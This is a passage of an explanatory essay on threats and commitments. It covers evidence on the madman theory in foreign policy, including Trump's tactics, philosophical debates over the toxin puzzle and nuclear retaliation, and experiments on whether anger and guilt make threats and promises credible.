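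She compared these reputations with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She measured general deterrence by whether another state started a dispute with the leader, and success in a crisis by whether a state the leader had challenged responded with military action.

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, corrected an error in the data on military power, which changed all the main estimates slightly and some of the conclusions. Applied to a case with an otherwise average risk, the corrected estimates imply the following chances:

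| | No reputation for madness | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state starts a dispute with the leader in a given year | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| The target of the leader's challenge responds militarily | 42% | 35% (difference not significant) | 59% |

The finding on deterrence is the stronger of the two. It rests on 62,384 observations, most of them covering a pair of leaders for all or part of a year, and the effect of a strong reputation held up in all the alternative samples that McManus tried. Causation could run the other way, since newspapers may call a leader crazy because he is in conflict with other countries. McManus reduced this risk by using reputations from the year before and controlling for recent disputes, but a leader who is already heading towards a confrontation may still attract both the label and the attack.

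The finding on crises is much less reliable. Leaders with strong reputations for madness started only about 15 of the 759 disputes (2%). The harmful effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years, and also when she kept only disputes in which the challenger wanted to change the status quo.

McManus did find that leaders of weaker countries seem to benefit from a slight reputation for madness. It made targets less likely to respond when the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power. This fits the objection about promises, because a weak country's neighbours have less to fear from it after they give in. But by the same reasoning, a mad reputation should damage deterrence less when the leader's country is weak, and the corrected results show that it does more damage. The evidence that broken trust explains the harm is therefore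 mixed.

### Schwartz's survey experiments

Researchers can isolate the effect of a leader's reputation more easily in survey experiments than in records of real disputes, because they can randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same situation. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) reports five such experiments. He found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also hurt the leader significantly at home, which could cancel out those advantages.

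Schwartz regards this as clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier work had found. It doesn't necessarily contradict McManus's results, because an experiment can show that describing a leader as mad makes people take his threats more seriously without capturing what happens when a government has to deal with him for years. People answering a questionnaire also risk nothing by choosing to defy him.

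A leader who seems mad may lose support at home, because voters generally want a competent leader, and foreigners may then doubt that he can keep up a threat that demands sacrifices. A leader could best avoid this by seeming mad only to foreigners. Nixon kept his version of the strategy secret from Americans, which would be much harder for a leader who makes his threats in public.

### Trump and the madman theory

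Donald Trump has openly said he values unpredictability. In 2017, when his trade representative proposed giving South Korea 30 days to make concessions, Trump reportedly told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". McManus argues that a leader who advertises the tactic weakens it, because he gives others a reason to think his madness is an act.

Writers disagree about whether the madman theory has worked for Trump. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), James Boys, who has written a history of the theory, credits it with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, new deals with Japan and South Korea, and higher military spending by NATO allies. But according to an essay posted by Tufts University, Trump's attempts at coercion in his first term largely failed.

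Both are judgements about a record, not tests of the theory, and the record is hard to interpret. NATO members had already promised in 2014 to spend more on defence, after Russia seized Crimea. Japan and South Korea might have made similar concessions to any American president who credibly threatened tariffs, since a threat from a much larger economy is worrying even if its leader is calm.

The Tufts essay allows that the madman theory might suit Trump, citing McManus's finding that a slight reputation for madness can help in a crisis. Her correction makes this less likely, because the benefit appeared only for leaders whose countries were militarily weaker than their opponents. The United States is stronger than nearly every country it bargains with.

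Others think the tactic becomes less effective with use. Latham (2026), in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, argues that unpredictability loses its force once everyone expects it. Boys, though more favourable, also thinks opponents are increasingly likely to call Trump's bluff as his approach becomes familiar. Unlike a poker player, who can bluff indefinitely at the right frequency, a leader using the madman tactic has to keep opponents believing he is irrational.

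Seeming mad enough does not guarantee success either. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, a review of Boys's book, reports that the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević asked the US envoy Richard Holbrooke whether Americans were crazy enough to bomb his country over Kosovo, and Holbrooke said they were. American aircraft were bombing Belgrade within a few months, so the threat was sincere but did not prevent the war.

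Trump's 2025 tariffs illustrate the problem of domestic backlash. Schwartz applied his findings to them in *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, published in Responsible Statecraft. Some governments offered to lower their trade barriers, and Britain agreed to limited concessions. But after voters and businesses reacted badly, and before he had reached any deal, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days. He then cut tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without getting any substantial concession. Schwartz concluded that foreign governments had learned where Trump's limits were.

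In the chain store model, this would be when the chain first shares a market and loses its reputation completely. Real observers should draw a weaker conclusion, because Trump has also carried out threats that others dismissed, including tariffs on allies and the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. A government deciding whether to defy him has to estimate how likely he is to carry out the particular threat it faces, and whether giving in would end the matter. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of a talk McManus gave during Trump's second term, identifies the second question as the main difficulty. In her view, a reputation for madness makes threats more believable, but the stronger it is, the harder it becomes to convince anyone that compliance will bring peace.

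## Whether it is rational to carry out a costly commitment

After a nuclear attack, a government may have no future opponents to deter, in which case retaliating would only add to the harm. Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that retaliation would not even serve the country's own interests. Yet the government may have been wise to sincerely threaten retaliation before the attack.

Suppose country A faces a 50% chance of an attack by country B that would do A 100 units of harm. If A intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 5%. Bluffing won't work, because B's spies would find out. Retaliating would do A another 20 units of harm and gain it nothing.

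Suppose A wants to deter an attack by B. If B attacks, A loses 100 by holding back and 120 by retaliating. Without an intention to retaliate, A faces a 50% chance of attack and loses 50 on average. If the intention cuts that chance to 5%, A loses only 6 on average, even if it retaliates whenever deterrence fails. The intention is worth having as long as it cuts the chance of an attack to below about 42%. But if B attacks anyway, A loses 20 more by retaliating than by holding back.

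The argument for retaliating anyway has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It was rational for A to become disposed to retaliate.
2. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational for A to retaliate.

The numbers support the first premise, so most of the dispute is about whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Dworkin (1985) writes in *Nuclear Intentions* that he and David Gauthier think that if making a threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification. He says Gregory Kavka and David Lewis instead treat these as separate questions.

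### Commitments that leave a choice

Fileva (2012) observes in a review of Schelling's *Strategies of Commitment* that he asked when one person has good reason to believe that another will keep a commitment, not whether the other person should keep it.

For many of his devices, it hardly matters whether carrying out a costly commitment is rational. A general who burns the bridges behind her soldiers leaves them no way to retreat. If A builds a machine that retaliates automatically, A's only decision is whether to switch it on, and an average loss of 6 is better than one of 50. The house buyer has no conflict either, because his bet makes walking away better for him.

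The dispute concerns only commitments that an agent could still break and would be worse off keeping. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, points out that the puzzle doesn't arise for a country threatening nuclear retaliation if it can bluff successfully, if its enemy fears that its leaders might lose control of themselves, or if retaliating would serve some real purpose. He thought the puzzle had nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy. But it also arises for anyone who has made a useful promise and could now break it in secret.

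### Parfit's armed robbery

Derek Parfit argued that acting on a disposition can be irrational even when acquiring it was rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he returned to an example he had earlier called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery".

A robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one if he refuses. Giving up the gold is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats now have no effect on him, and since the man is in no state to help the police, the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

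Taking the drug is the man's best option, but while its effects last, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that his actions under the drug are still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, because the act results from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, since the man is trying to defeat his own aims.

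The example is a strong objection to the general claim that it is rational to act on any disposition worth acquiring. Whether it settles what A should do is less clear, because the drugged man can't weigh reasons at all. He is rather like the retaliation machine, whereas A's leaders would retaliate deliberately, knowing the cost.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, discussed a similar case, mainly as a problem about morality. A defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and retaliation would do no more harm than the attack, or about as much. But if the attack happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka drew three conclusions:

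- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention.
- It can be right for such a person to try to corrupt himself so that he can form it.

People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, because that act is its main effect. A deterrent intention, however, succeeds by preventing the situation that would call for the act. Forming it raises A's expected payoff by 44, while carrying it out can only leave A 20 worse off.

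The reason a good person can't form the intention also applies to an agent that cares only about its own losses. A knows it would do better to hold back after an attack. If it is rational, it expects to hold back, so it can't simply decide now that it will retaliate. Kavka thought a good person in this position would have to start some process, such as re-education, that might make him vengeful. In effect, he would be leaving the decision to a future self who was a different person.

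Kavka argued that a defender can try to acquire the intention and also bluff in case the attempt fails, although bluffing alone might seem easier than changing one's character. When the possible disaster is large enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) removed the enemy and the innocent victims from the problem. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

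| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended at midnight to drink it | $1 million and a day of illness | $1 million |
| Didn't intend to | A day of illness | Nothing |

She would gladly be ill for a day to earn $1 million. But by the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and either way she is better off not drinking. She can foresee this at midnight, so she expects not to drink, and therefore doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention and then change her mind doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, or paying a hypnotist to implant the intention.

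Kavka explains the difficulty by saying that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for the act. The $1 million is a reason to have the intention, but not a reason to drink the toxin. Similarly, a large reward for believing that the Earth is flat would make the belief worth having, but wouldn't be evidence for it. *Reasons to Intend* notes that philosophers sometimes call such rewards "state-given reasons", because they come from the value of being in a certain state of mind. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers who discuss the puzzle agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

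The puzzle therefore casts some doubt on the first premise of the argument for retaliating. It may be best for A to have the intention, but A may be unable to form it while remaining rational. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) examines an attempt to reverse this reasoning, which holds that if it is rational to drink the toxin, the woman can intend to drink it and collect the money. This solution needs a separate reason to think drinking is rational, which Gauthier tried to supply.

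### Gauthier's defence of acting on the disposition

Gauthier began with agreements. Suppose two people can each do the other a favour that is worth 10 to the recipient and leaves the giver 4 worse off. If both keep their word, each gains 6. Someone who plans to accept the favour without returning it gains 10 if the other person doesn't realize this, and nothing if they do, because they won't deal with her. If people detect her plan more than 40% of the time, she does better on average by being genuinely trustworthy.

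Gauthier called his theory constrained maximization. As Darwall describes it, a person should keep mutually beneficial agreements of this kind, and otherwise do whatever is best for herself. Gauthier claimed that keeping them is rational even when she could profit by cheating. In 1984 he extended this reasoning to nuclear threats.

Gauthier argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that he could consistently judge it rational to form the intention to retaliate but irrational to retaliate, because these are separate acts done at different times. Parfit added that, to succeed, a deterrent policy needs the intention or disposition to retaliate, but not the later harmful acts. He regarded those acts as side effects, and argued that someone can accept the risk of a side effect without thinking it rational to bring it about.

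Gauthier also argued that people do better if they accept his theory than if they accept the ordinary one, which requires each act to have the best expected result for the agent. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories conflict, so Gauthier's must be false if the ordinary one is true. If the ordinary one is false, it doesn't matter that people who followed it would have reason to adopt Gauthier's. Gauthier later stopped relying on the ordinary theory, but Parfit thinks the argument still fails, because a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier himself accepted that false beliefs about rationality would still be false if a demon rewarded people for holding them.

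Lewis makes the best point in Gauthier's favour. To intend to retaliate, A must have something that would move it to do so, which seems to require a desire. If A acquires that desire, retaliating serves an end it now has. But Lewis answers that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what A wants.

MacIntosh gives changes of this kind a much larger role. He proposes that when an intention would be useful, a rational agent should first change its aim to one that carrying out the intention would serve. Kroon describes a possible obstacle in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. If rationality requires more than serving whatever ends one has, a rational agent may be unable to adopt senseless revenge as an end.

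Instrumental rationality sets no such limit. If A came to value revenge at more than 20, retaliating would be its best choice. But retaliation would be rational because A now wanted revenge, not because the disposition to retaliate had once been useful. So a change of ends can justify retaliation without supporting Gauthier's principle.

### How Gauthier changed his view

Parfit tested the principle using an imagined case of someone who stays sane. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and wants to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, since threatening such a person is normally pointless. In a careless moment, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

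Gauthier at first accepted that the second man should refuse and die, because the man had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later added a condition: the man must still have reason to believe that acquiring it had made his life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had saved the man's life some time ago, and that rescuers had just landed on the beach. The revised test still implies that the man should refuse to give up the coconut, although giving it up would soon set him free.

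Parfit suggests that Gauthier could require the disposition to be useful at the time of the act. The man should then hand over the coconut. But this test also allows people to break promises when they can do so secretly and profitably, and Gauthier wanted to show that this is irrational.

The three tests lead to different conclusions about whether A should retaliate. Under the original test, it should. Under the revised test, it should if its threat has done more good than harm overall, for example by preventing an earlier attack. Under the third test, which requires the disposition to still be useful, A should not retaliate.

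*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) instead compares carrying out a plan with never having adopted it. A person who drinks the toxin ends up with $1 million and a day of illness, which is better than never having formed the intention, so she should drink. If A retaliates, it loses 120, but it would have lost at most 100 without the threat, so it should hold back. On this view, a rational agent could give sincere assurances but couldn't sincerely threaten to do something that would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

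The obvious objection to Gauthier's comparison is that it leaves out the best option, which is to keep the money and pour the toxin away. He answers that someone who reasons like this could never have intended to drink, so she wouldn't have the money. That is true at midnight, but it gives her no reason to drink in the afternoon if the money is already in her account. MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theories, properly understood, make neither assurances nor threats rational.

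### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended sticking to a plan in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it unless she learns something she had not allowed for. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what she will prefer at each later stage and considers only plans she would then be willing to carry out.

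If A is sophisticated, it can't rely on itself to retaliate, so it needs the retaliation machine. If the machine costs 3, a sophisticated A loses 9 on average, while a resolute A loses only 6 because it doesn't need to buy one. Resoluteness would also help the player in the Allais draw who would pay to avoid hearing some news, since she could hear it and still refuse to trade.

These savings show that resoluteness is useful, but critics can again ask why a useful trait makes each resulting act rational. By the time B attacks, A has already saved the cost of the machine, and retaliating won't add to that saving. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's answers to the puzzle.

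McClennen can reply that his critics assume what they need to prove, that a rational agent may consider only what happens from now on. He compares a person's earlier and later selves to people who can all gain by coordinating. This comparison fits the toxin case better than the failed threat. By the afternoon, the woman is $1 million richer because of her plan, so her later self has shared in its benefits. After an attack, A may have gained nothing from its plan, so the comparison gives it little reason to lose another 20.

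### Bratman on plans and regret

Michael Bratman gives plans more limited authority in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argues that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate their actions. Someone who decides to fly home on Sunday can arrange the rest of her week around the flight, and would waste time by reconsidering the decision every morning. It is therefore rational to have a habit of not reconsidering plans without good reason.

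This habit still allows her to drop a plan that is clearly pointless. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman asks whether an agent would be glad, once the plan was over, that she had kept to it. A pianist who has decided not to drink before a concert may want wine when someone offers it, but she will be glad afterwards that she refused, so she should keep to her plan. The woman with the toxin would regret drinking it, and A would regret retaliating, so neither should go ahead.

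One objection is that a later attitude has no special authority over a present one. Fileva describes Schelling's example of a woman who asks not to be given anaesthetic during childbirth, begs for it when the pain comes, and later thanks the people who refused her. Schelling doubts that her thanks prove anything, because she would have given a different answer during the pain. Bratman can reply that anyone who makes plans already cares how they turn out, so her attitude at the end matters to her now. This reply is convincing for the pianist, who wants the same thing before and after dinner, but less so for someone whose preferences keep changing.

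Gauthier would object that an agent who reasons in Bratman's way can't win the $1 million. Bratman accepts this, because he thinks an agent can choose only among the things still under her control.

### Decision theories that assess policies

Other theories assess the agent's whole policy, including its effects on people who predict what she will do. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent acts on the policy that would have looked best before she learned what situation she was in. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) similarly proposes that an agent choose as if she were determining the output of her decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other people's accurate predictions of it.

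If B predicts A's response before deciding whether to attack, A loses 6 on average with a policy of retaliating and 50 with a policy of holding back. A should therefore retaliate even once B has attacked. The woman with the toxin should likewise drink it, because the scanner's result depends on what she would do.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes an agent who must take one of two boxes. He can see a bomb in the left box, which will kill him painfully if he takes it. The right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected him to take the right one. MacAskill says that functional decision theory recommends the left box, because someone with that policy almost always finds no bomb there and saves $100.

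Defenders reply that an agent who would choose the left-hand box will almost certainly never see the bomb. That is a good reason to want the policy beforehand, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to take the left-hand box once he has seen the bomb in it.

Even when we judge policies, retaliation isn't always best. If B ignores threats, the chance of an attack stays at 50%, and A loses 60 on average with a policy of retaliating and 50 without one, so A should hold back. A should also hold back after an accidental attack, provided it can recognise one and B can't fake one, because sparing B would not weaken the threat.

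### What country A should do

The answers below assume that B reacts to A's real intentions and that A still cares only about its own losses.

| View | Should A form the intention? | Should A retaliate after an attack? | Should the woman drink the toxin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each act judged separately (Kavka, Lewis, Parfit) | Yes, though it may have to change itself first | No | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
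| Gauthier in 1994 | No | No | Yes |
| Simple resolute choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bratman's regret test | No, because it should expect to hold back | No | No |
| Policies judged in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defenders of retaliation judge it from a time before the attack, when A could still gain from its policy. An agent who consistently uses that standard will do better on average against opponents who can predict it. But A's only end is to reduce its losses, and after the attack it loses 20 less by holding back. Retaliating is therefore instrumentally irrational unless A's ends have changed. The case for drinking the toxin is stronger, because the woman is still far better off than if she had never planned to drink it. But she too does better by not drinking it once she has the money.

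An agent who accepts this conclusion is at a disadvantage if others can read its intentions. B will know that A would hold back, so A must rely on something else to deter B, such as a machine, a delegate with different aims, or leaders who would be too angry to hold back.

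## Whether anger, guilt and overconfidence serve people's interests

Leaders who would be too angry to hold back can deter an attack without having to talk themselves into retaliating. In the late 1980s, the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer proposed that ordinary emotions work similarly. In their theory, anger makes threats credible and guilt makes promises credible, because each moves a person to follow through even though it leaves her worse off at the time.

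Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) describes a man whose $200 briefcase tempts a thief. Taking the thief to court would get the briefcase back but cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. If the owner cares only about money, he won't sue, and a thief who knows this can safely steal from him. But a thief who expects him to be angry enough to sue anyway will leave the briefcase alone, so the owner keeps it without losing any earnings.

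Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, makes the same point about honesty. Someone who blushes when she lies will sometimes embarrass herself. But people who know she blushes can believe what she tells them, so they will trust her in dealings where they would avoid a better liar.

Guilt and anger may also correct for impatience. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, people give too much weight to immediate gains, so they may be tempted to cheat today even when a good reputation would benefit them in the long run. Guilt counters this temptation better than the prospect of losing a reputation does, because people feel guilt immediately.

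In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), Hirshleifer describes emotions that depend on what the other person has just done. The same person can be generous to someone who treats them well and vengeful towards someone who doesn't, and both reactions give others a reason to treat them well.

### The trust game and the ultimatum game

Economists study these emotions with two games. In the trust game, an investor has $30 and can keep it or send it to a partner. If she sends it, the experimenter doubles it to $60, and the partner decides how much to return. A partner who cares only about money would return nothing, so an investor who expects this keeps her $30 and he gets nothing. If she expects him to return $40 because he would feel guilty about cheating her, she should send the money. She then ends up with $40 and he has $20, so his guilt benefits both.

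In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say $100. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If he refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. If the responder would be angry enough to refuse anything below $40, the proposer's best offer is $40. This anger helps the responder entirely at the proposer's expense, since the sum to divide stays the same.

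Real players behave more like the emotional responder. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* (2024) notes that responders nearly always accept fair offers but often refuse offers of less than 40% of the total, and refuse much less often when they think a computer made the offer. In trust games, partners commonly return some of the money.

### When nobody can see who is committed

Both examples assume that the other player knows what kind of person she is facing. Suppose instead that some responders are committed to refusing anything below $40, while the rest are calm and would accept $1. If proposers can't tell them apart and a share q of responders are committed, an offer of $40 leaves the proposer with $60 for certain, and an offer of $1 leaves her with $99(1 − q) on average. The higher offer leaves her with more on average only if q is above 39/99, or about 39%.

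| Share of committed responders | Best offer | Committed responders get | Calm responders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 39% | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Above 39% | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Committed responders never earn more than calm ones. Their anger raises everyone's offers when they are common, but when they are rare they give up a dollar each time. So hidden anger that starts out rare can't spread by making the people who have it richer.

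Anger that makes people refuse low offers might survive for a while once it is common, because it then costs them very little. If proposers who mean to offer $40 offer $1 by mistake 5% of the time, a responder who always refuses the $1 loses only five cents on average. Gale, Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1995) showed in *Learning to Be Imperfect* that generous offers can persist because the pressure to stop refusing low offers is so weak that random errors can offset it. But on this account anger is a nearly harmless mistake, whereas Frank argues that it benefits the person who has it.

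Guilt serves people less well when others can't see it. An investor who can't tell honest partners from cheats will send her $30 only if more than three quarters of partners would return $40. Even then, a cheat she trusts keeps $60, while an honest partner keeps only $20.

Economists have reached similar conclusions about games in general. In models of the evolution of preferences, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, people's preferences determine how they play, and the preferences that bring the most money or offspring become more common. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved in *Evolution of Preferences* that if players can't see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game with payoffs counted only in money or offspring. Honesty in the trust game is therefore unstable when preferences are hidden, because the partner would earn more by keeping the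 $60.

When others can see a player's preferences, however, some departure from caring only about her own payoff benefits her in almost every game, because it changes how others treat her. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed this in *What to Maximize If You Must*, and also found that such departures can survive when others see them imperfectly. Frank's theory therefore requires people to have some way, though not a perfect one, of telling who would take revenge and who would keep a promise.

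### Checking for cheats

Frank argued that honest people and cheats can coexist if finding out who is honest takes effort. Suppose an investor in the trust game can pay $2 to learn whether her partner is honest. Checking is better than keeping her money if more than 20% of partners are honest, and better than trusting blindly if fewer than 93% are. When the share of honest partners is between 20% and 93%, every investor checks, so honest partners earn $20 and cheats earn nothing.

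Honesty then spreads until about 93% of partners are honest. At that point investors gain so little from checking that some stop. Once a third of investors trust without checking, a cheat earns $60 a third of the time, which averages to the same $20 that an honest partner earns, so neither type has an advantage. This explains why there might always be some cheats, but not how honesty first became common, because when fewer than 20% of partners are honest, nobody finds it worthwhile to look for one. Frank's answer is that honest people gain enough from dealing with each other that they would make a special effort to find one another.

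### Faked anger and sincere smiles

A responder would do best to look committed without being committed. Suppose 10% of responders are committed, and 80% of committed responders and 10% of calm ones have a visibly fierce temper. When a proposer sees the temper, there is a 47% chance that the responder is committed, so she offers $40. Committed responders then average $32 and calm ones $4.90.

Calm responders now have a reason to act fierce. If more than about 14% of them do, the chance that a fierce-seeming responder is truly committed falls below 39%, and the best offer to everyone becomes $1. The few truly committed responders reject it and get nothing. Anger can therefore protect people only if it is hard to fake.

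Frank's argument relied on blushes, facial muscles and tones of voice that people can't easily control. Collins doubts that these signs are enough, because many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may do badly mainly because others find out what they have done, in which case their reputation matters more than how they look or sound.

Photographs contain some information about who will refuse a low offer. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) photographed responders before telling them which game they would play. Observers later saw pairs of photographs, one of a person who had refused a low offer and one of a person who had accepted. They picked out the refuser roughly 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

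A signal this weak has little effect on offers. If 55% of committed responders and 45% of calm ones look fierce, the look changes a proposer's best offer only when between 35% and 44% of responders are committed. A slight link between looks and temper might help anger stay common, but it could hardly help anger spread when it is rare. People who live together have far better evidence, because they can see or hear about each other's past quarrels. When Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers see what responders had previously accepted, responders demanded more, although some were presumably building a reputation deliberately rather than acting out of anger.

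*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. Online proposers divided $1 after watching a short video of the responder, who was really an actress with a prepared message. She demanded either 50% or 70% of the money, with an angry or neutral face. Proposers offered more if she looked angry when she demanded 70%, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%.

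The theory predicts this pattern, since people often refuse less than half anyway, so a demand for 50% needs no further support. The pattern also counts against the simpler idea that proposers just give more to angry people. But a trained actress performed the anger, so the experiment is equally good evidence that faked anger can work. The proposers also had only cents at stake, and someone selling a house would probably look harder for signs of acting.

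In another of their experiments, pairs talked face to face before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not the smile used the muscles around the eyes that are supposed to mark real pleasure. Their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate, though Reed and DeScioli cite other experiments in which they were. Some partners may have distrusted the smile, and others may have seen a chance to exploit the person smiling.

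Promises and threats can change what people do even though anyone could make them. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson had one player decide whether to invest 60 kronor, which would grow to 100. The other player then proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could refuse. Investors who threatened to refuse low offers got better ones. Letting the other player make promises worked even better, because these players mostly kept their word and more people invested. In *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* (2014), Schniter and Sheremeta consider people who have broken someone's trust and who often regain it with just a promise or an apology. It is hard to explain why anyone believes these words unless enough people would feel bad about going back on them.

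### Refusing when the proposer loses nothing

If anger makes people refuse unfair offers without regard to consequences, they should sometimes refuse even when refusing achieves nothing. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) using the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gives up her own share but the proposer keeps his. They also used a private version in which the proposer never learns of the refusal.

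In the standard ultimatum game, 60–70% of responders refused unfair offers. In the impunity game, where refusing costs the responder money but leaves the proposer's payoff unchanged, 30–40% refused, and the rate was similar when the refusal was private.

Frank's theory can explain this waste. A responder who refused only when it would do some good would accept $1 in the standard game too, because refusing can't improve an offer that has already been made. Anger therefore works as a commitment only if it makes people refuse without considering whether refusing will help. It will then sometimes make them refuse where the threat of refusal couldn't have deterred anyone, but according to the theory, they gain enough in other situations to make up for it.

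People may also refuse out of habit, because in daily life others usually find out what they have put up with. Or they may want to impress the experimenter. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (2012) addressed this with stricter anonymity, and some responders still refused in private. More refused in public, so concern for reputation seems to add to whatever drives private refusals. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* gives another possible explanation, that responders simply don't want to take part in an unfair exchange.

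Yamagishi and his colleagues also controlled which offers responders saw, for example by showing some of them only unfair ones. A responder who suspected that no real proposer had made the offer might not have believed that her refusal would leave the proposer unharmed.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, tried to avoid this problem. They had 156 students play 48 rounds in randomly changing pairs, with real proposers in the same laboratory. Each proposer could offer an even split or keep 80%. Only the responders knew whether they were playing the ultimatum or the impunity game, so proposers could not make lower offers when responders could not punish them.

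Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they reported being angrier in the impunity game. Sensors on some participants' faces detected slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning did not predict refusal. Buskens and his coauthors conclude that people refuse because they want to punish the proposer or make the payoffs more equal, and that anger doesn't override this aim.

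The anger measure was weak because participants rated their feelings only after all 48 rounds. The highest average was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately" angry, so the experiment provides little evidence about rage. It does provide strong evidence that most people, even when annoyed, notice whether a refusal will hurt the proposer.

This damages the commitment theory less than it first seems to. In the standard game, a responder who will give up $20 for revenge is just as committed to refusing as one who is too angry to consider the consequences. In the impunity game, she can't get revenge, so she takes the money. If Buskens and colleagues are right, the theory is wrong to claim that anger makes people ignore consequences altogether, but the proposer in the standard game still has good reason to fear a refusal.

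### Envy, status and self-worth

The best-known rival explanation is that people dislike unequal results. In a model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), a responder who ends up behind the proposer has a utility of

U = own money − α × (proposer's money − own money),

where α measures how much she minds being behind. With α = 2/3, accepting $20 out of $100 is worth 20 − ⅔ × 60 = −20 to her, and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. She would refuse anything below about $29. In the impunity game, however, refusing $20 leaves her $80 behind and is worth −53, so she should accept. The model therefore can't explain Yamagishi's private refusals, though it fits the low rate that Buskens found.

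A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain why responders' refusals depend on what else the proposer could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) compared responses to an offer of 2 points out of 10 when the proposer had different alternatives. If the alternative was an even split, 44% of responders refused. If the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% did. The offer was equally unequal in both cases, so responders must have been reacting to the proposer's choice. A disposition to deter bad treatment should work this way, because there is no point in punishing someone who couldn't have treated you better.

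In *I'm Worth More than That*, Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010) found that people who generally had more positive and fewer negative feelings refused more unfair offers, and suggested that such people think they deserve better. This fits poorly with the idea that people refuse because they can't control their anger, but self-respect could commit someone to refusing as firmly as anger could.

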